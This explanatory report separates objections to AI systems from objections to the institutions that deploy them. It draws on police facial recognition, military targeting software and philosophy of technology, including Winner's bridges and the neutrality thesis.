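# Objections to AI and Objections to the Institutions That Deploy It

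## What is the difference between objecting to AI and objecting to its deployer?

People who oppose an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be objecting to different things. Some object to the technology itself, no matter who uses it. Others object to the army, company or government office that runs it, and would distrust that institution even if it used much simpler tools. Many object to neither on its own, but to what the institution can do with the technology. All three objections appear in disputes over military AI, police cameras and the largest AI companies, often in the same petition.

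The *deployer* of an AI system is the organisation that uses it, such as an army, a police force, a hospital or a ministry, whether or not it built the system. People sometimes disagree about who the deployer is. In New Orleans, a private organisation called Project NOLA runs about 5,000 cameras, the newer ones with built-in facial recognition, and city police officers send it photographs of people they want to find. According to Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, the police department dismissed complaints about this by saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. On that view, Project NOLA is the only deployer, but Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, thinks the police are one too.

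The term "AI" also needs a definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses a legal one, which describes AI as an engineered system that pursues objectives set by humans, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and learns from data. The paper argues that critics should name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one often does not apply to another. This is true even within one camera network. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the police will use AI to monitor crowds and read licence plates as well as to track suspects. Someone who objects to facial recognition may not mind the licence plate reading.

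### Four objections to one camera network

Suppose a city's police run a network of street cameras with facial recognition. The software measures each passing face, compares it with a watchlist (a set of photographs of people the police want to find) and alerts an officer when it finds a likely match. Hong Kong has such a network. It has installed more than 5,000 police cameras since 2024, according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), and switched on facial recognition in November 2026. The force wants 60,000 cameras by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). Besides receiving alerts, operators of such a network can pull up every recorded appearance of a named person and reconstruct that person's movements across the city, as Stanley describes. They could also map who appears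 with whom.

Now suppose four residents oppose the network, each for a different reason.

One of them holds that no machine should identify people in public, however well it works and whoever runs it. This is an *in-principle objection*, one that would stand even if the system worked perfectly. Pure examples are hard to find. A joint statement by rights groups, which Statewatch (2021) published, comes close. It quotes the view that making the human face an object of measurement touches human dignity even without any threat of oppressive use, but the same quotation mentions the "powerful companies and governments" in control of the process. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, from the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, also comes close, calling the technology too dangerous for police use "whether it is fully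 accurate or not". But Guariglia objects specifically to police use and starts from the claim that police cannot be trusted with the tool, while an in-principle objection would apply even to a better deployer.

Another resident doesn't mind machines recognising faces but thinks this one gets them wrong. This is a *performance objection*, and it no longer applies once the system is reliable enough. Shaun Thompson's case supports the objection. Police wrongly flagged him as a criminal while he was on his way home from volunteering with an anti-violence group in London. Officers surrounded him and held him for half an hour, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Officers working from printed photographs also stop the wrong person, so the obvious standard for "reliable enough" is the *human baseline*, which is how well people do the same task in the same institution without the AI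 system.

In-principle and performance objections are both *technology objections*, because they would apply no matter who deployed the system. But a wrongful arrest is not always evidence for a technology objection. Guariglia cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely broke their own protocol by arresting the software's most likely match without investigating first. When the match was wrong, their failure to investigate let the software's error lead to an arrest.

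The third resident complains that this force abuses whatever powers it has. She is making an *institutional objection*, one that would stand whatever tools the deployer used. She would probably also oppose giving the force more officers or wider search powers. Her evidence is the force's record, which in New Orleans includes secretly using live facial recognition for two years in breach of a city law that barred it as a "surveillance tool". A resident can reasonably treat this as evidence of how the department treats rules in general.

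The last of the four may think the police behave tolerably at present, but he opposes the network because it lets them follow everyone at little cost. This report calls his argument the *amplification objection*, meaning that the system makes a particular deployer more powerful, or less answerable, than it would otherwise be. The term is not standard, but the argument is older than the current cameras. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a GPS tracker that the government had attached to a suspect's Jeep and monitored for four weeks without a valid warrant. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that such tracking, because it is cheap and secret, escapes the ordinary checks on abusive policing, namely "limited police resources and community hostility". Justice Samuel Alito observed that four weeks of traditional surveillance would have required a large team of agents,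 several vehicles and perhaps aircraft.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani then tried to turn the point into a rule that courts could apply, based on what each method of tracking costs. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Soltani estimated that satellite tracking was 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow a suspect. The argument assumes only that expense had helped limit surveillance, as law does, so it holds even if the police are not wicked.

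The word "amplification" has a history in development studies. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) described technology as primarily a magnifier of existing institutional forces. Magnifying good institutions would be welcome, so an amplification objection always assumes something about the deployer, even if only about what a future government might do with the same cameras.

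Campaigners seldom make only one type of objection. In August 2026 eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police, an English force, to halt its plans for live facial recognition. In their letter, which Open Rights Group (2026) published, they complain that the technology treats "everyone as a suspect by default", which might be an in-principle objection. They cite a 14-year-old boy whom London police stopped after facial recognition misidentified him (performance) and rights abuses that they trace to the absence of national legislation (institutional, though the institution at fault is partly Parliament). They also warn that routine scanning would deter people from protesting or speaking to journalists, which is closest to amplification. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which of these objections the signatories would drop if circumstances changed. Signatories may also disagree among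 themselves. In a joint statement on Scottish policing that Big Brother Watch published, the organisations say that they "hold differing views", ranging from incompatibility with human rights to discriminatory impact.

Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, sorts the same opposition differently, distinguishing four attitudes to police technology. Some people trust the police to run it. Others see each new tool as a trap for the less powerful and want a ban. Technocrats want rules and audits. Ferguson prefers the "tyrant" approach, which assumes that the government will abuse the power and builds checks from that assumption. Because these groups differ in how far they trust power and what they think can restrain it, people who share an objection can fall into different groups. Two residents may both fear cheap mass tracking but disagree about whether courts and local oversight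 bodies could ever contain it.

### Terms from the wider debate

The same four objections turn up in disputes over weapons and over the largest AI models, where a few more terms are needed.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. This excludes drones whose pilots choose each target. It also excludes software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides, which Wood and colleagues treat separately as decision support.

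*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. The companies usually also run their models as services. The developer and deployer are therefore often the same firm, so it is hard to tell an objection to the model from an objection to the company.

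*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what its user wants, as when a camera network follows a journalist on an officer's orders. Worry about misalignment is an objection to the technology, since the fault would be present whoever deployed the system.

A *threat model* is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps and under what conditions. Project NOLA provides an example. A privacy researcher who obtained police emails told Stanley that when an arrested person appeared to belong to a gang, the organisation's staff had looked for associates on social media and added their pictures to the watchlist, with no auditing. In this threat model, an operator adds someone to the watchlist because of their associates, a camera raises an alert, and officers stop a person who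 has done nothing wrong. The condition is that nobody reviews the list. No step requires the software to make a mistake, so a more accurate system would not prevent the harm.

### Why the distinction matters

Each objection calls for its own evidence and its own remedy. For the camera network they look roughly like this:

| Objection | Evidence that bears on it | Remedy that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
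| In-principle | Little or none; the dispute is over what people are owed | A ban on the practice for every deployer |
| Performance | Error rates, set against the human baseline | Better software, testing, human checks |
| Institutional | The force's record under its existing powers | Reform or outside control of the force, with or without cameras |
| Amplification | The cost and reach of tracking before and after, and the checks that remain | Warrants, narrow watchlists, short retention, or refusing this tool to this force |

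A concession that meets one objection can leave the others untouched. According to the Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner, an officer is to review each match before approaching anyone. That is a reasonable answer to someone worried about errors, but not to someone who objects to the scan itself, because the camera has already measured the face by the time the officer looks. The force addresses a different worry when it describes the technology as "just another tool to fight crime". That description amounts to denying amplification, and human review does not make it true.

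Hong Kong's police have made fuller promises. They told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that officers would assess whatever the system flagged and that the force would keep personal data for at most six months (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). The time limit is relevant to amplification, although six months of footage from across a city is still far more than officers on foot could gather. The police also named national security among the network's purposes, and a retention limit doesn't address a resident's objection to how the authorities use that phrase.

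Objectors can misjudge their own case in the same way. According to Statewatch's *England* (2026), the London police reported a single false alert from almost half a million faces scanned in a trial in Croydon, south London. The force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the figure. Statewatch opposes most uses of the technology, but accepted that arguments about inaccuracy were likely to become less convincing. That would weaken a campaign based only on misidentification, but not one based on the scale of scanning. Police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces over two years and made 117 arrests, and they would have scanned just as many with flawless software. Conversely, a reformed force with an excellent disciplinary record would satisfy people who object to the institution, but its software would be no more accurate.

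There is some evidence that better technology reduces some objections to AI but not others. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about automating many occupations. Respondents judged each job first with AI as it was, then with AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations. For a small group of jobs, including clergy and childcare workers, the improvement made no difference. The study separates objections about performance from objections of principle quite well. But as the institute describes it, the questions varied the AI's quality and cost, not who would own it, so the study cannot show how much of the remaining resistance was distrust of employers.

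The same confusion can lead to bad policy. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors. It could free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times the patients and dismiss four colleagues. The outcome depends on the managers' incentives, so improving the assistant would not settle it. The essay concedes that markets and technology shape each other, but holds that society still faces separate choices about each. Some scholars reject even this separation and deny that anyone can judge a technology apart from the institutions that make and use it.

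## How can one tell which objection someone is making?

One can change one fact about the case and ask whether the person would still object. This is more reliable than going by the wording of an objection, which often doesn't show its type. The table lists three such changes and the answers to expect from someone who holds only one of the four objections.

| Objection | Better deployer, same system | Same deployer, flawless system | Same deployer, people instead of the system |
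|---|---|---|---|
| In-principle | Stands | Stands | Lapses |
| Performance | Stands | Lapses | Lapses if people make fewer or milder mistakes |
| Institutional | Lapses | Stands | Stands |
| Amplification | Usually lapses | Stands, and may grow | Lapses, unless the deployer can afford enough people |

A fourth test is to ask which system the person means by "AI". It identifies what the objection is aimed at, whatever its type.

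### Change the deployer and keep the system

One way to tell is to describe the system exactly, then imagine it in the hands of an organisation that the objector trusts. Suppose a resident objects to the police using face-matching software, but would accept a hospital using the same software to find patients with dementia who had wandered off the ward. She objects to the police, or to what the software lets them do, rather than to face matching itself. To find out which, one can ask whether she would still think the police abuse their powers if they didn't have the software. If she would, her objection is at least partly institutional.

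Researchers can make a similar comparison in a survey. *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Schenk, Müller and Keiser, 2024) reports a study in which 578 German speakers read short stories about an AI, a simple computer program or a person diagnosing cancer, choosing job applicants or checking facts for a newspaper. The stories independently varied whether the organisation was near the top or the bottom of a ranking, so the study could measure reactions to the organisation and the machine separately. They also varied whether the work turned out well, whether it came with an explanation and whether it was biased. On a seven-point scale, participants rated using a person 1.17 points more acceptable than using AI, a slightly bigger gap than the one between a good and a bad outcome. They also found AI more acceptable in a highly ranked organisation than in a poorly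 ranked one. But a ranking measures prestige, and a hospital can rank low without abusing people, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would react to a deployer they had reason to fear.

The main weakness of this test is that changing the deployer usually changes the use as well. The hospital's watchlist would contain patients, and a match would summon a nurse instead of a police officer. A resident who changes her mind could be reacting to the new deployer or to the new use. A neighbouring police force with a better record is a fairer comparison, but some scholars argue that certain technologies require a certain kind of institution, in which case there may be no fair comparison.

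Deep distrust can also look like principle under this test. Someone who expects every government to abuse surveillance will reject the cameras under any police force, and so will someone who thinks face matching is wrong in itself. Asking about a user with no power over anyone, such as a woman whose computer sorts her holiday photographs by face, helps to tell them apart.

### Suppose the system works perfectly

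This time the deployer stays the same, but the software makes no errors. One could ask a resident who opposes the cameras because officers stopped an innocent boy whether she would still want them gone if the software never misidentified anyone. If she would, misidentification is not her only reason.

Friis and Riley used a version of this test in their survey on automating jobs, asking about AI that outperformed people. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they also measured "moral repugnance", the feeling that a use of AI is wrong whatever its benefits. They found that people objected morally to using AI's abilities in some jobs, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner. In others, such as cashier, people were ready to accept more automation than AI could yet provide.

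The difficulty is that a system could be perfect at different things. Lavender, a database that the Israeli military uses, is a hard case. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Lavender gives people a risk score based on factors such as their phone calls, their social media connections and how often they move house, then flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. A flawless Lavender could be one that always calculates the score as its designers intended, one that flags only real combatants, or one whose recommendations lead only to lawful strikes. An objector might accept the last of these and reject the others. But whether a strike is lawful depends largely on what the army does with the recommendation, so that version of "perfect" assumes that the army acts properly as well as that the system works.

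For some tasks, no system can fully meet every reasonable standard. Computer scientists have proved that several common definitions of fairness conflict, so a risk score that satisfies one will usually violate another. An objector who asks for a "fair" system may therefore need to say which kind of unfairness she would tolerate.

### Replace the system with people doing the same task

One test is to keep the deployer and the task the same but imagine people doing the work. For police facial recognition, this would mean officers with excellent memories for faces standing on every street corner and radioing ahead whenever they recognised someone on the watchlist. A resident who would object just as strongly to this is objecting to what the police are doing rather than to the software. If he wouldn't object, the next step is to ask why. He may think officers would make fewer mistakes, or that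 a person should do the recognising. He may also be relying on the fact that no city could pay for so many officers, which is an amplification objection.

A fair comparison has to measure algorithms against real human decision-makers, prejudices included. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, 2019) argues that critics often neglect this when they complain that nobody can see how an algorithm reached its decision. Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. People can give reasons afterwards, but those reasons may not describe how they actually decided.

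The paper concludes that algorithms should normally meet the same standard as people, which is to give the kind of reasons that people use to justify their actions to one another. For a car insurance quote, it might be enough to tell the driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had driven less at night. She doesn't need a map of the network's internal connections, any more than she would need a scan of a human underwriter's brain. Higher stakes justify a stricter standard for both people and machines. The main exception is that regulators might reasonably demand more of AI if it could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

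In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it equally acceptable. People's hidden thought processes are much alike, and long experience has made them fairly predictable, but AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. Managers know roughly what a prejudiced officer does, but a program might discriminate in a way that nobody has thought to look for, while giving plausible explanations for each decision. Hill adds that if some people were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, nobody should trust them with decisions either. On this view, a stricter rule for AI is not a double standard, because the rule depends on how predictable and safe the decision-maker is.

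This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that equal transparency means equal risk. It is stronger against a new system with wide discretion than against a narrow one that independent testers have studied for years. Engineers can also inspect and change software in ways that nobody can with a person's brain, which is a practical reason to ask more of software. In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down. Investigators could trace the fault to a design that relied on one sensor, and engineers could then change the design.

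Objecting to an AI without comparing it to human decision-makers can itself do harm. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz, 2020) describes an experiment that randomly assigned business decision-makers to see different arguments activists use against AI. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. The algorithm may have been biased in those cases, but that was a poor reason to prefer a more biased process.

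The result of this test also depends on how one describes the task. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 participants were more favourable to AI when it checked compliance with moral standards than when it made moral decisions. Many reasoned that a machine has no ulterior motives. A camera that "checks a list" may therefore meet less resistance than one that "decides who is a suspect", even if the software is identical. Scale is also a problem, because officers working from memory could not have checked the millions of faces that the cameras in Essex scanned. Anyone applying the test must either shrink the task to what a realistic number of officers could do or imagine an unrealistically large police force.

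### Name the exact system meant by "AI"

Someone who opposes "military AI" may be thinking of a drone that chooses its own targets, but the army's list of AI systems also includes software for finding documents. One can ask the speaker to replace "AI" with a description of a particular system and its job, then check whether the objection applies to the next system on the list.

Wood and colleagues work through such a list for the armed forces, sorting systems loosely into four groups.

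| Group | Example | Typical worry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Lavender; Primer's software for translating and summarising intercepted Russian speech | False alarms, and officers who defer to the output |
| Autonomous targeting | A South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock onto a target without its operator | Unreliable recognition of targets |
| Process optimisation | Software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance | Missing data from aircraft that were destroyed |
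| Bureaucracy | GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's policy documents | Summaries that alter terms with a precise legal meaning |

A criticism of one AI system may not apply to another, even within the same group. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, identifies people from photographs, so racial bias and false matches are obvious concerns. Primer's software processes speech, so a person's appearance has little bearing on it, but it could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious because its developers had not trained it on that dialect.

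The same is true between groups. Software that recommends targets may let officers hand over a decision about who lives or dies. For a missile that homes in on a target within limits its operator has already set, the main question, according to the paper, is reliability. The South Korean missile's developers trained it on more than 800,000 images, which by the paper's calculation amounts to less than ten hours of video at ordinary frame rates. GAMECHANGER, according to the paper, meets a real need while raising few concerns. A campaigner who wants to keep AI out of the military altogether would have to explain what is wrong with GAMECHANGER or ask for a narrower ban.

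Naming the system still doesn't show whether a critic objects to it or to its deployer. Wood and colleagues focus on systems and, for reasons of length, set aside the contexts in which armies deploy them, but they acknowledge that context usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible. A critic who names Lavender, for example, might accept similar software in another army or reject it everywhere.

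Not everyone who speaks of "AI" in general is being careless. Schenk and colleagues found no difference in how people reacted to self-learning AI and to a simple computer program, which suggests that some participants objected to automation of any kind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated the mental and moral qualities of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Ratings varied among the AIs, but on three of the four qualities people consistently saw AIs as different from everything else. An objection to the whole category can be sincere, but the objector still has to defend it for the mundane cases.

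Precise descriptions can also mislead. Gospel is an Israeli system that helps select buildings and other infrastructure as targets. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has defended it by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet. The comparison may be technically fair, but it leaves out the bombing of targets that the system helps select. A useful description has to include what happens after the system produces its output.

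### When the harm comes from the combination

Changing one thing at a time works well if the system and the deployer each cause separate harm, but badly if most of the harm comes from combining them. The following example and its numbers of wrongful stops per year are invented. Two police forces serve similar cities. Courts and an oversight board hold one to account, and nobody holds the other to account.

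| | Without the system | With the system | Added by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable force | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Unaccountable force | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| Added by lack of accountability | 200 | 780 | |

Start with the accountable force and no system, at 100 stops. Introducing the system alone adds 20. Removing accountability alone adds 200. If these effects simply added up, doing both would add 220, but it adds 800. The remaining 580 is the *interaction*, the part of the harm that appears only when both causes are present:

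900 − 300 − 120 + 100 = 580

Suppose a critic of the technology and a critic of the police argue about what is to blame for the extra 800 stops. The first says that withdrawing the system from the unaccountable force would prevent 600 of them. The second says that making the force accountable, while letting it keep the system, would prevent 780. Both are right, but their figures add up to 1,380 rather than 800 because both include the same 580 stops. Those 580 stops happen only when the force both has the system and is unaccountable, so there is no fact about which of the two really caused them.

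Northcott, in *Comparing apples with oranges*, discusses a similar problem in biology, which is whether genes or environment were more responsible for a particular plant's height. Biologists learn to treat the question as meaningless, since the plant needs both to have any height. The police example is less extreme because some wrongful stops happen anyway, but most of the increase, like the plant's height, requires both causes.

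Moral arguments face the same difficulty. Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one respect and attribute any moral difference to that factor. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these "contrast arguments" and criticised their assumption that factors simply add up. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives a counterexample: a knife and fork are very useful together, but either alone is of limited use. Similarly, someone who tested the cameras only in the accountable city would find 20 extra wrongful stops and might call the system nearly harmless, whereas someone who tested them in the other city would find 600.

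There are conventions for dividing the total anyway. One is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that gives each cause the average of what it adds across all possible orders in which the causes could be introduced. The system adds 20 if it comes first and 600 if it comes second, for an average of 310. The lack of accountability adds 200 or 780, for an average of 490. The two shares add up to 800. The method splits the interaction evenly, giving 290 to each cause, but this split is a rule of the method and isn't based on anything about the police.

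For decisions about the system, a city council would find the four original numbers much more useful than the two Shapley shares, because the shares don't show how much the system's effect depends on the force using it. Suppose that in a different pair of cities the system added 310 wrongful stops a year to any force, and the lack of accountability added 490 with or without the system. The Shapley shares would be the same, but an accountable force that bought the system there would cause 310 extra wrongful stops a year, instead of 20. In the original example, withdrawing the system from the unaccountable force prevents 600 stops, nearly twice the system's share.

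In practice, nobody has all four numbers. A city can compare its own force before and after it installs the cameras, but it can only estimate what a differently run force would have done with them. Much of the disagreement between critics of the technology and critics of the police is about what the missing numbers would be.

### Stated reasons and real ones

The tests so far assume that people know their own reasons and report them honestly, but either assumption can be wrong. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) traces some of the anger about biased AI to the feeling that it is dehumanising for a machine with no understanding of fairness to make important decisions at all. Someone with that feeling may talk about bias because it is the more familiar complaint, then find that an unbiased system doesn't satisfy her. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that initial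 moral intuitions guide later reasoning, based partly on the finding that most opponents of AI in its survey said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. But someone with a carefully considered principle could give the same answer, so it doesn't prove rationalisation.

A campaigner with several reasons will also sensibly lead with the one her audience can act on. A court can rule on discrimination, but it will not hear a general complaint that the police are untrustworthy. A newspaper reporter wants a person who suffered. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, arguments about bias made managers abandon AI and expect more lawsuits and bad publicity, which suggests why bias is an attractive choice in business. A union that mainly wanted to protect recruiters' jobs might therefore do well to talk about biased hiring software.

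This need not be dishonest if the campaigner believes what she says. But if the developers later fix the bias, she must either give up or give the reason she had held back, and her opponents will accuse her of changing her objection.

Asking what would change a person's mind can help identify the real reason for their objection. The answer is more informative than a list of complaints because it commits the speaker to something others can check. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) classified participants' written explanations as cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, or rule-based reasoning, which treats an action as right or wrong in itself. It also examined what might make participants reverse their decision, such as better performance, a different way of using the system, or different effects on society.

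A group's behaviour is usually even better evidence. It helps to know whether the group opposed the same police force's earlier tools, whether it has ever criticised shops that use the same software, and whether it kept campaigning after the error rate fell. A group that kept campaigning may still have had two sincere reasons for objecting from the start.

Deployers also choose their reasons. A police force that answers every complaint with an accuracy figure is treating all its critics as if they objected to the system's performance, perhaps because accuracy is the one thing its supplier can fix. If the software leads officers to stop innocent people, the performance objection is sound, even though the force may be right that some critics would oppose a perfect system.

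## Can a technology be judged apart from the institutions that use it?

Imagining a system under a better deployer only makes sense if the system would stay the same when its deployer changed. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether it would. Some hold that tools are neutral and that only their users can do right or wrong. Others think some tools favour certain people or forms of authority, whoever uses them. Still others think technology and institutions shape each other so thoroughly that nobody can properly describe one without the other.

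### Are tools neutral?

The *neutrality thesis* is the claim that technology has no moral or political value of its own, and that only its uses do. The same knife can murder an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one. Many engineers take the thesis for granted, but few philosophers defend it explicitly. Heyndels names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt, who did so in a 2014 article called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument like this:

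1. If an artefact contains values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify them by examining it.
2. Nobody can identify values by examining an artefact.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second premise, Pitt imagines looking for values in the plans for a road bridge. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing about the height marks it as a moral choice rather than an engineering one. He adds that people see different things in the same object. A university president may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any.

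Miller rejects both premises. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what they are for. A value can therefore be present without being obvious. Miller also offers a test for identifying values, under which an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and nothing else could reasonably justify those features.

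That last condition is hard to meet even for the bench, since its manufacturer could say that the bars help older people stand up. It is harder still for general-purpose AI, because the abilities that let a language model write propaganda also let it write a school newsletter, so they have plenty of other justifications. But Miller presents the test as sufficient, not necessary, so a system that fails it may still not be neutral.

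Even if Pitt is right, most objections to AI survive. A resident who thinks no machine should identify people in public is objecting to an activity, and she can do so without believing that the camera contains a value. A performance objection only requires the system to make mistakes. A neutral tool can also be unsafe to hand out. An essay from the IEET, a technology think tank, points out that guns make it much more likely that people will be killed in a particular way. That is a reason to care who has guns, and it is essentially an amplification objection.

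### Designs that settle a dispute

The American political theorist Langdon Winner makes the best-known case against the view that technology is neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argues that a design can settle a political question before anyone uses the technology. A design makes some ways of living and working easier than others for as long as the technology lasts. Winner concludes that communities should examine new technologies as carefully as they examine new laws.

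One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the end of the 1970s, the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner attributes this to decades of research that tended to serve large farming businesses, and stresses that nobody plotted it.

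Another example is a Chicago factory that made reaping machines. In the 1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines that produced worse castings at a higher cost. Unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone.

Winner uses both stories to make the same point, but they differ once we imagine another owner. If a workers' cooperative had bought McCormick's machines, it would have made bad castings without breaking a union. The harm came from what McCormick wanted, so an objection to the institution fits better. A cooperative of small farmers might have shared a harvester and stayed in business, but the pickers would still have lost their jobs. For them the machine itself was the problem, at least in an economy where people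 needed that work to live.

### The dispute over Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is also his most disputed. Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred unusually low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses meant the bridges to block twelve-foot buses and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from the public park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

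Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputes most of this. American parkways already excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Other roads led to the beaches. Caro's evidence about the purpose of the bridges came from two interviews, one with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event.

Later measurements give Caro some support. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, usually by a foot or more, according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. This is evidence that Moses wasn't merely following the usual practice, but it doesn't establish his motive or answer the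 point about the ban on buses.

If the law already kept buses off the parkways, the low bridges kept nobody else out while the law lasted. They would begin to matter if the law changed, because a legislature can repeal a ban much faster than it can raise two hundred bridges. A design can therefore keep a policy going after the people who made the policy have gone. This claim is more modest than Winner's but easier to defend. How well it applies to software depends on how easily someone can change the software. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) extend the bridges example to social media algorithms, which a company can alter overnight.

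### Technologies that need a certain kind of authority

Winner also makes the stronger claim that some technologies come with a particular form of authority that no redesign can remove. He distinguishes technologies that *require* a social arrangement from those that are only *strongly compatible* with one. An atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship, because nobody can safely leave its use to a vote or to chance. Solar panels are compatible with local democratic control, since a village can own and understand them, but a large company can own them too.

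It also matters how much of society the required controls affect. A democracy can try to confine the bomb's chain of command to the armed forces. Winner feared that the controls needed for plutonium, which some engineers wanted to recycle as reactor fuel, would be impossible to confine. Thieves could use plutonium to make a weapon, so governments would feel compelled to vet workers, tap telephones and place informers among ordinary citizens.

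If a technology really requires a certain kind of authority, changing the deployer doesn't help, because any deployer would have to organise itself the same way. But people in charge have an interest in exaggerating how much authority is necessary. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways and other large systems needed hierarchies of professional managers. Supporters of workers' control replied with the examples of car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Winner left the dispute open, but he noticed how readily managers dismiss any appeal to justice by saying "that's no way to run a railroad". He also conceded that the need for authority can depend on context, since a ship may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea but only a caretaker in dock.

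### Technology and institutions that shape each other

Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other, often reject the choice between blaming the tool and blaming its user. In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) uses *co-production* to mean that people's ways of knowing the world are inseparable from their ways of living in it. She applies the idea mainly to scientific knowledge, but says it holds "even more forcefully" for technology.

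Applied to a technology, the argument is roughly that institutions' aims shape its design, because institutions decide which problems engineers work on, what they measure and what counts as success. Once in use, the technology changes what the institutions can do and how they see the people they deal with. On this view, a description of either alone leaves out part of what shaped it.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour applied similar reasoning to Pitt's slogan about guns. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he argues that when an angry man takes a gun from a drawer, both the man and the gun become different. The man may have wanted only to injure someone, but now he wants to kill. Latour concludes that neither people nor guns kill on their own, and that responsibility is shared. He similarly says that it is the U.S. Air Force that flies, not its B-52 bombers.

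*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large AI models to institutions such as markets and bureaucracies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people companies paid to rate the model's answers. The paper also contrasts the models with intelligent agents, a contrast that has weakened now that companies deploy models as agents. The comparison with institutions still holds, because the models still depend on this human work.

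Co-production is convincing as a warning against incomplete descriptions, but it doesn't follow that nobody can judge the parts separately. A husband and wife may shape each other over forty years, and their friends can still think that one of them is kinder. Investigators of the Lion Air crash could identify the reliance on a single sensor as a fault, even though commercial pressures may have influenced the whole aircraft. Latour's account has a similar gap, because it holds that man and gun share responsibility without specifying how much belongs to the man, the only one of the two a court can imprison.

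### Does frontier AI need concentrated capital and secrecy?

A few companies train most of the leading AI models, at enormous cost, and keep the details secret. If the technology requires this, an objection to concentrated power is also an objection to frontier AI. If it doesn't, the objection is to how these companies and their investors have chosen to build it.

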